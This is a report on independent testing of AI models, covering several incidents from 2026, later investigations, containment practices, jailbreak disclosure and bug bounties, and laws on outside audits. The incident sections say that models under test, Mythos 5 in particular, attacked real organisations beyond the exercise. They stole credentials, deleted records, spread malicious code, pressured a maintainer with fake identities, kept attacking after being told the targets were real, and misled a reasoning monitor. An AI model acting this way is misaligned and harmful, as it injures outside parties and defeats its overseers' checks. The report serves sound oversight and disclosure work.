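| Who noticed | Anthropic, by July 24 | Anthropic, in August | AISI's security team, July 28 |
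| Who told those affected | Anthropic, from July 27 | Anthropic, by September 9 | AISI, partly with GitHub, by August 4 |
| When the public learned | July 30 | September 9 | August 4 |

Meta and Google have had cases too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists a Meta model among those that went beyond a hacking exercise, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The division of roles also matters in these cases, because a company that built its own test environment has no contractor to share the blame with.

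### The environment built by Irregular

Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment were connected. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection until July.

Opus 4.7 caused the most serious damage when, in four runs, it attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's September assessment adds that the model deleted records, which the July announcement had not mentioned. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and it used what it collected to get into a security company's database. The internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

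Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations before its announcement, and neither had noticed anything. The January intrusion went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. It started a full search only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its large security programme that spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

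Anthropic also listed checks that could have prevented the intrusions or exposed them sooner, such as testing every connection beforehand, watching the logs live and reading more of the transcripts. Either company could have done most of these, and when a check is open to two organisations, each may assume the other has done it. For example, Irregular might have expected Anthropic to notice anything odd in the transcripts, while Anthropic might have expected Irregular to deliver a sealed network.

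Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with the engineering practice of studying failures without assigning blame. The practice is a good way to get candid answers from staff and contractors, but it doesn't settle who should pay to repair a company's damaged database.

### A bad setup or a badly behaved model

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the model itself does not act as its developers intended. The company argued that the models had been misinformed about the internet and so had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. If that explanation is right, much of the responsibility falls on whoever configured the network.

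Six weeks later Anthropic partly took this back. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The company also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own statements.

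The new explanation moves responsibility back towards the developer, because a contractor can close a network connection but can't retrain the model. It doesn't excuse the open connection, and Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment.

Anthropic was right to disclose the intrusions within a week of finding them, even though it got part of the cause wrong. But a company that investigates its own accident has a stake in what it concludes, and people tend to keep believing early explanations. Publishing the facts in July without yet stating a cause would have been safer.

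### The British test

AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, it found 19 actions against real people and organisations that went beyond the test, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

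Responsibility is easier to assign here because one organisation, AISI, made nearly all the decisions and was frank about them. It had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Some of its prompts wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and it had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring flagged the activity three days after it began, and AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

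Anthropic's first response also focused on testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company's call for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". By October, the company had examined its model's role as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs.

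Better instructions might not have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the worst run for AISI in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the summary the model used to keep track of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 samples. The researchers note that a tester would normally put such an order in the prompt, where a model might be more likely to follow it.

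They also found that six of the seven models they compared frequently attacked in situations where the same models, if asked directly, said an attack would harm real people. A tester therefore can't rely on a model's good answers about an exercise to predict what it will do during one.

AISI knew that the connection was open and deliberately allowed it, so someone is responsible for that decision and can be asked to explain it and can change it, even though it may look worse than Irregular's mistake. In the Irregular tests, nobody weighed the danger of internet access because nobody knew the models had it. AISI also found its problem in days rather than months, though with only one case of each kind, the difference may be partly luck.

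### New rules for containment

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It has since resumed them, and has asked every organisation that runs such tests with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Keep the test in an isolated environment, without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the environment first, under close human supervision.
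- Confirm that the exercise has a solution within the rules.
- State the permitted targets and actions in the prompt, as instructions to the model rather than claims about its surroundings.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that breaks the rules.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. For outside tests, it leaves most of the containment to the tester, which makes sense because the tester controls the network. But the developer knows more about what an unreleased model can do, and a small evaluator may struggle to contain a model that is better at hacking than its own staff. In the riskiest cases, where a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably catch and stop a model that goes outside the test's limits.

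AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluation work around October 1, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped. The Australian government's cyber security website also has guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*.

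Containment can make a test less informative. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour entirely in simulation, so the model could not reach real people. But Järviniemi and colleagues left that model out of their replay of the July incident because it was so aware of being in a simulation that they didn't trust the results.

The same doubt applies to the better results from newer models. In Anthropic's recreation of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested better training may have contributed to such improvements, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models had recognised a test. Testers would be unwise to loosen their precautions on this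 evidence. AISI (2026) likewise holds that an environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Records and warnings

Anthropic could look for old intrusions only because it had kept its transcripts. Its first search covered about 141,000 runs but missed a set in which models had internet access. After finding a fourth incident in that set, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

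Transcripts are only part of the evidence. A monitor that Anthropic tried, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because it too accepted the model's argument that its targets were simulated. Network logs don't have this weakness, but the organisation that built the environment may hold them. A contract should therefore settle who keeps which records, for how long, and who may read them after an accident. Anthropic's published practices require monitoring but set no period for keeping logs.

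They also contain no rule about warning victims. Anthropic began notifying the affected organisations three days after it identified the first three intrusions. That was fairly quick, since it also had to work out whom to call, but the company set its own timetable. It is less clear what would have happened if Irregular had noticed first. Under confidentiality terms like those OpenAI has published, a contractor might need the developer's permission before telling an outside organisation what the model had done. An exception for urgent warnings would solve this without exposing much about the model. Incident reporting laws may require notice to a government, but that does not ensure that anyone tells the victim.

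A tester may also worry that it will lose access if it is candid. Anthropic left AISI out of the tests of Mythos 5.1 soon after the July incident. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes both events. The timing doesn't prove that the incident was the reason, but AISI depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. A tester in that position would find it easier to report an accident if it were required to.

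### Who pays

The Record reported that the incidents raised questions about liability. Suppose the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered spends $200,000 on investigating the intrusion and replacing its credentials. It could ask Anthropic to pay, because Anthropic ran the model, removed the safeguards and wrote a false prompt. Anthropic might reply that Irregular should have sealed the network. Irregular might reply that Anthropic never made its requirements clear, or that a safer model would have stopped.

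A contract between Anthropic and Irregular could settle how they split the bill, but it would not bind the security company, which never signed it. That company might have to prove who had been careless, using records that only Anthropic and Irregular hold. A simple rule would have the developer compensate the victim first and recover a share from the contractor later. The developer usually has more money, and the victim would not have to sort out a misunderstanding between two other companies. But a contractor that expects the developer to pay may take less care, unless the developer does seek the contractor's share.

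This rule fits the British case less well, because AISI designed the test and opened the connection. If Anthropic had to pay for those decisions, developers would have a strong reason to refuse government testers. But making AISI pay for everything would ignore the evidence that the model behaved unusually badly. A victim may also face special rules when suing a public body.

Insurance could compensate victims when an evaluator is too small to pay for the harm it causes. A developer could require each tester to carry a policy, or buy one that covers all its outside tests. Insurers might also improve containment if they inspected the test environment before agreeing to cover it. But they would have few past incidents on which to base prices, and an ordinary policy might not cover an attack launched by the policyholder's own test.

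### METR's investigation

In September, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents in Irregular's environment. METR can read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and interview Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but both sides must consent to an extension.

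METR's involvement produced a result before the investigation had properly begun. Anthropic was collecting material for METR when it found the transcripts it had missed, which revealed the January intrusion. An outside investigator can be useful simply because the company has to put its records in order.

The access Anthropic describes covers its own transcripts and staff, which should be enough to study why the models behaved as they did. To determine how the misunderstanding arose, METR would also need Irregular's messages and network records, or at least Irregular's cooperation. Irregular worked with Anthropic on the original review and was conducting its own investigation at the time.

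AISI is also giving METR transcripts and access for an independent review of the British incident. AISI is one of METR's funders, and strict new duties for testers would apply to METR too. Neither fact makes METR a bad choice, since few other organisations have the skills, but both matter when judging its conclusion about how much of the blame belongs to the tester.

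## Reporting flaws without a contract

Anyone with an account can try to break a released AI model, and many researchers do so without asking the company. They have not signed the secrecy terms that bind contracted testers, so they can publish what they find. Some discovered, for example, that people could get past some models' safeguards by writing in less common languages. But every user accepts the company's terms of service, which usually forbid the prompts that a safety test requires. The company can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue, and it may never respond when a researcher reports a flaw.

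### Account bans and legal threats

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't tell how common the suspensions were or whether the companies had good reasons. The one case it describes is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who found that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or refunds, and blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

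In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around technology that protects copyrighted work. Software companies have used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against security researchers. The nearest example from generative AI in the 2024 paper is OpenAI's defence against a lawsuit by the New York Times. OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had hacked its model by researching it.

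The threat can affect research even if no company sues. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers choose milder attacks than they would like, or tell only a few friends about their most sensitive findings. This evidence comes from informal conversations with people who went ahead with safety research, so it leaves out anyone the risk deterred completely. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, likewise says many researchers report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

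### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Some had safe harbours, but mostly for traditional security flaws, such as a way into another user's account. These promises did not clearly cover jailbreaks, the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to let suspended users appeal.

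The paper proposed two promises. In the legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules, and would waive any terms of service that forbade their work. In return, researchers would avoid harming users, protect private data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of good faith. A criminal would gain little from claiming to be a researcher, because the protection depends on conduct. The protection is more limited for work on image generators, because producing some images is a crime whatever the purpose and a company can't waive criminal law.

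The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. This is harder, because a red teamer and a real attacker may type the same prompts. One solution is for universities or nonprofits to vet researchers and give them access through traceable keys, with the vetting organisation responsible for any misuse. The other is an independently reviewed appeals process. Vetting is better for researchers, who can lose weeks of work waiting for an appeal, but a company could choose only friendly organisations to do the vetting.

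More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour. OpenAI had already extended its own to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper, though the scope remained unclear. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, still stated that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. The brief relied on the 2024 review, so it is weak evidence about what had changed since. It also noted that companies had promised the White House in 2023 to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities".

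The biggest step since then came in January 2026, when HackerOne, a platform for bug bounties (programmes in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws), introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can choose to adopt. The safe harbour explicitly covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. HackerOne tells companies not to decide alone what counts as good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. Participating companies also agree to support researchers if someone else takes legal action over authorised work, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said that a 2022 Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

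This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. But a company can adopt the standard without widening the scope of its bounty, and HackerOne's description covers legal action but does not promise that researchers will keep their accounts. Some companies have also kept their older terms. In a May 2026 policy for its security bounty, which runs on HackerOne, Anthropic still offered protection only to people it judged, "in our sole determination", to have acted in good faith.

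### Whom to tell about a shared flaw

Researchers protected by a safe harbour may still not know where to report a flaw. At a 2024 workshop, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, compared AI with traditional security testing, which has rules about whom to tell and when. If hundreds of businesses use a flawed model through an API, it is unclear whether the finder should tell only the developer or those businesses too. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises the discussion.

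In software security, coordinated disclosure is an established way to report flaws without a contract. The finder reports a flaw privately to the company and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period. If several companies have the same flaw, a coordinator can contact them all. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988.

In 2025 more than 30 AI researchers proposed a similar system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), they called for a standard report form, rules for good-faith testing, legal and technical safe harbours, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would pass reports between companies and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers did about them. A central body is especially useful for AI because a trick that works on one model often works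 on others with similar training data or designs.

### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI, which many of the same people released in the summer of 2026, turns part of this plan into software. The person reporting a flaw first answers whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system rejects the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but a full report can have up to 30.

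The table shows parts of a sample report by Longpre and colleagues, based on an attack that copied part of a commercial model.

| Part of the report | What the sample contains |
|---|---|
| System | OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Description | The attacker recovered the final layer of some models' weights by using API features that showed and adjusted word probabilities |
| Severity and frequency | High; uncommon |
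| Evidence | Steps for repeating the attack, including the mathematics |
| Rule broken | The expectation that weights stay secret, and possibly the terms of service |
| Plan to publish | Yes, within 30 days |

The last row is important because a company needs to know how much time it has. Of the 12 existing systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the forms from CERT and Google included it. Just three systems accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's security bounty to 53 for a database run by the research organisation MITRE. Researchers wanted short forms, but companies wanted to know the exact version of the model and whether the person had used it through a website, an API or another company's product.

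FLARE-AI uses the answers to suggest recipients, which can include developers, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents. The reporter chooses among them, and the system converts the report into a machine-readable format. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models could notify all five at once. The reporter can also download the report and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

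When it launched on July 1, 2026, the reporting system was still a demo. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, explained that it could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. People who found flaws still had to contact any other organisations themselves, which could take a day or more for a dozen organisations. Anthropic likewise asks people who find a flaw in several companies' services to report it to each company separately.

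So far, only the FLARE-AI form itself has been tested. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found before. They pointed out confusing terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option, which the developers then fixed. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. It also can't make a company respond to a report, however well organised the report is.

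In a larger experiment at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024, hundreds of red teamers tried out coordinated disclosure for AI. They received documents describing what a model was supposed to do, and had to support their reports with statistically valid evidence. An independent panel settled disputes, which the form alone can't do. The same prompt may get a harmful answer once and a refusal the next time, so the finder and the company can reasonably disagree about whether a flaw exists.

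### What companies accept and let finders publish

Most companies have better channels for ordinary security bugs than for jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete programme for jailbreaks. Both write from experience, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. The table combines their comparison with the companies' own terms.

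| Channel | Jailbreaks | What the finder may publish, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Yes, for accepted applicants; up to $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they took part; a jailbreak only with consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Yes, for accepted applicants; up to $50,000 | Nothing about prompts, answers or findings without permission, under the terms for GPT-5.5 |
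| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks | Yes, from anyone; unpaid | The finding, once the finder has agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's security bounty | No | A security flaw, after written confirmation from Anthropic |
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | No | The announcement sets no terms for publication |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | No | Their disclosure programmes, where they exist, exclude jailbreaks |

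The biology bounties put people who find flaws under contract, and they then need permission even to warn the public that a jailbreak exists. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also gives the company the right to publish whatever participants submit. OpenAI has made its programme permanent and doubled the top reward, which gives people more reason to sign but doesn't shorten the time they must keep their findings secret.

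Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that these agreements allow someone who reports a jailbreak to one company to tell another company about it. This is the worst feature of the current system, because the more models a jailbreak works on, the more companies need to know about it. By contrast, Anthropic's security policy explicitly allows researchers to report similar flaws to other organisations.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that people outside the bounties have no safe way to report a dangerous biological jailbreak directly. That is too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal jailbreaks of this kind, but it fits other companies better. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, at the email address the company had set aside for such reports. The email included redacted evidence that the model had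 given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply.

The silence may have been carelessness, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company might avoid acknowledging a dangerous flaw because doing so creates a record that victims could later use to show negligence. If lawyers do worry about this, a better reporting form won't help much.

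When OpenAI (2026) launched its public safety bounty in March, it invited reports of attacks that hijack an AI agent and make it leak a user's information, provided they work at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks in general, but OpenAI may still reward a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear remedy. This is a sensible way to avoid thousands of reports about rude answers, but it also favours flaws that are easy to fix over serious ones that are harder to fix.

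### Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks

In June 2026 the American government forced Claude Fable 5 offline for two weeks over a reported jailbreak. When the model returned, Anthropic launched its most open reporting channel, a public programme for jailbreaks that get the model to help with hacking. Finders don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave credit outside pressure for these terms, since Anthropic kept much stricter ones for biology. Another explanation, compatible with theirs, is that knowledge about hacking is more useful to defenders than knowledge about biology, so openness about hacking does more good.

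Anthropic also published a draft scale that rates the severity of cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A jailbreak that reveals a well-known software flaw scores 0, because any scanner could find the same flaw. With a public scale, someone who reports a jailbreak can at least challenge the company's judgement, but Anthropic's biology bounty uses an internal grading scheme.

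The programme still requires finders to coordinate the timing of publication with Anthropic, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no date after which finders may publish without its agreement. Anthropic may be quick and reasonable, but without a deadline a finder can't tell whether it is slowly fixing the flaw or politely refusing to fix it.

### A deadline for flaws that have no clean fix

Deadlines work well for software because a programmer can usually correct the faulty code. A model has no single line of code that makes it answer a dangerous question. Developers can train it to refuse, or add a classifier to block the answer, but a slightly different prompt may still work. Google says it keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". The Decoder reported that Anthropic has conceded it is "probably impossible" to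 make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Publishing a prompt at a 90-day deadline therefore helps attackers if the weakness is still there.

The objection applies to some flaws, but not as many as it seems to. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security at CERT, estimated that ordinary secure programming would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Those flaws can have an ordinary deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples. A model's unfair treatment of job applicants may take years to correct, but keeping it secret protects nobody, so the finder could publish it immediately.

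The hard cases are dangerous jailbreaks that a company can't reliably block. An indefinite embargo on reporting them would hide the worst problems for longest. Under its draft scale, Anthropic may rate a jailbreak as more severe because no fix is available soon. Customers and governments have the most reason to know about such a flaw. Even without a fix, the company can restrict who can use the model, watch for the attack or withdraw the feature.

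A fair deadline would therefore apply to the company's response and to publication of the flaw's existence, with a separate decision about the prompt. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets three companies' models to help with a biological weapon:

1. The researcher or a coordinator tells all three companies on the same day, and the clock starts for all of them.
2. Each company acknowledges the report within three business days, as Anthropic already promises for security bugs.
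3. Within 30 days, each company states what it will do, and the researcher can test any fix.
4. After 90 days at most, the researcher may publish the flaw's existence, its severity, the models affected and each company's response.
5. The prompt and the harmful answers stay secret until the attack no longer works on any of the models, or until an independent expert decides that publishing them would do little harm.

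The 90-day limit comes from software and may be too long for AI. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks after publishing the system card for Mythos 5.1, so a researcher who reported a flaw when the card came out would still have been waiting to publish when the next model arrived. A shorter limit would suit flaws that a company can block with a classifier, and if attackers were already using a flaw, that would be a good reason to warn people at once. For bugs it finds in other people's software, Anthropic already allows itself to publish sooner if this would help defenders against ongoing attacks, and later if a patch is unusually hard to deploy.

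Models that anyone can download need a different rule because the developer can't fix copies people already have. The deadline could give the developer time to warn users and improve the next version, but waiting longer for a fix would achieve nothing. The prompt might have to stay secret for as long as people use the model.

Even a short announcement of a flaw can attract attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this risk and propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable period has passed, while keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential. Under their proposal, an independent organisation would grade each flaw, notify every affected company and relevant government body, and publish how long the fixes took. Until such an organisation exists, researchers' main leverage over a company that is slow to fix a flaw is the freedom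 to publish, which the biology bounties require them to sign away.

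## Laws and bills on outside testing

By December 2026, few laws required anyone outside an AI company to examine its models. Illinois had gone furthest by requiring yearly audits, but these don't start until 2028, and they check whether a company follows the safety rules, not whether its model is dangerous. California and New York only require companies to disclose how much outsiders were involved. In the European Union, companies must test their most powerful models by attacking them, and those that signed a code of practice have promised to bring in outside testers as well.

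The table compares the main rules. "Large developers" are companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Outside test | Who picks or approves the tester | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Not required; staff may do the testing | The company | The EU's AI Office, on request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
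| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Required, with two exceptions | The company | The AI Office | None of its own | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | At the European Commission's discretion | The Commission | The Commission | As for Article 55 | August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Large developers | Disclosure only | The company | The public, in summary | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
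| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Disclosure only | The company | The public, in summary | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Yearly compliance audit, plus disclosure of any tests | The company, within rules on competence and independence | The public and the state, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
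| California SB 813 | Auditors who want a state designation | Not required | The state designates; the company hires | The client; the state sees methods, not findings | Loss of designation | January 2027; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling certain audits | Not required | The state registers; the company hires | The audited company | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement | January 2029 |

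A company with revenue of $10 billion could face a penalty of up to $300 million under European law, but at most $3 million for a repeat offence in Illinois.

### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (red teaming). The article does not specify who should do the testing, and the Act's preamble mentions internal and independent external testing as alternatives.

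The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. A company can sign it to show that it complies with Article 55. Signatories promise to have qualified independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, evaluate their models for systemic risks. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can also skip it if it looked for outside evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

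The exception for similar models is sensible for minor updates, although the company makes the comparison itself. The exception for a failed search is easier to abuse, because a company that offered testers only three days and kept a right to block their report might well attract no good evaluators. However, the report on each model that signatories send to the AI Office must include any available reports from outside evaluators or justify having none. Signing the code is also optional. Meta declined in 2025, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

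The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Article 92 allows this when a company's documents are not enough to show whether it complies with the Act, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. This is the closest any current law comes to a true third-party test, because the regulator picks the tester and can fine a company that refuses access.

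In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules for these evaluations. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) explains that the draft would give evaluators access to the model's weights, the computers that run it and everything the provider's own employees can access. Few invited testers get that much access. The Commission could also order the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing, which would help keep test questions from the provider.

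Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, supports these powers but found gaps in the draft. It tells the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with AI companies over the previous 12 months, but not research grants or free computing power, and it doesn't require experts to declare conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, restricts experts who worked for drug companies in the previous three years. The draft also sets no minimum length for an evaluation and doesn't require the Commission to publish even a summary of the findings. The public could therefore learn less from a compulsory European test than from a voluntary one by METR.

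### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It requires a large developer that releases a new or substantially modified model to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

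A company that used no outside testers can comply by saying so. The law doesn't require companies to disclose who the testers were, which version they tested, how long they had or who could edit their findings. A short passage in a system card may be enough. The requirement is still useful because it lets customers distinguish a company that used no outside testers from one that used them but didn't mention it.

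Two other duties in SB 53 may do more for outside testing than the disclosure rule. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how they use third parties to assess risks. If a company promises in its framework that outsiders will test every major model, and then skips a test, the attorney general can seek a penalty. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But companies' lawyers now have a reason to promise as little as possible in the framework.

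A 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes amendments to SB 53 that would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give a young industry time to grow. The final law left out the audit requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without strong outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

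New York took a similar path. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act dropped the third-party audit in earlier drafts and lowered the fines. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, then signed the amended version in March 2026. The amended law requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York also creates an office to oversee the law within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks.

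### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois kept the audit requirement that California and New York dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit a significant new obligation with no equivalent in the other two states. Most of the rest of the law closely follows California's SB 53.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls. The audit does not require anyone to test a model. If a company's framework promised that an outsider would spend one week testing each model for biological dangers, the auditor would check that the testing lasted a week and that somebody senior was responsible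 for it. The auditor could approve the company's compliance without considering whether a week was long enough.

The company chooses and pays the auditor, who needs no licence but must have shown competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. Payment can't depend on the results, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other, a term the law doesn't define. It would presumably exclude an auditor who owned shares in the company, and less clearly a business partner, as Accenture is to Anthropic. The AI Evaluator Forum sets a stricter condition, which rules out other significant commercial business between the two sides.

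Auditors have a legal right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company may require them to read the materials on its premises, limit their notes and forbid copies. These are ordinary precautions for secret material, and auditors are still better off than contractors, who need the company's permission to see it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for access to the report, the company may still redact it. Legislators seem to have expected the state to hold unredacted reports sometimes, because they exempted such reports from public-records requests, but the law gives officials no clear right to one.

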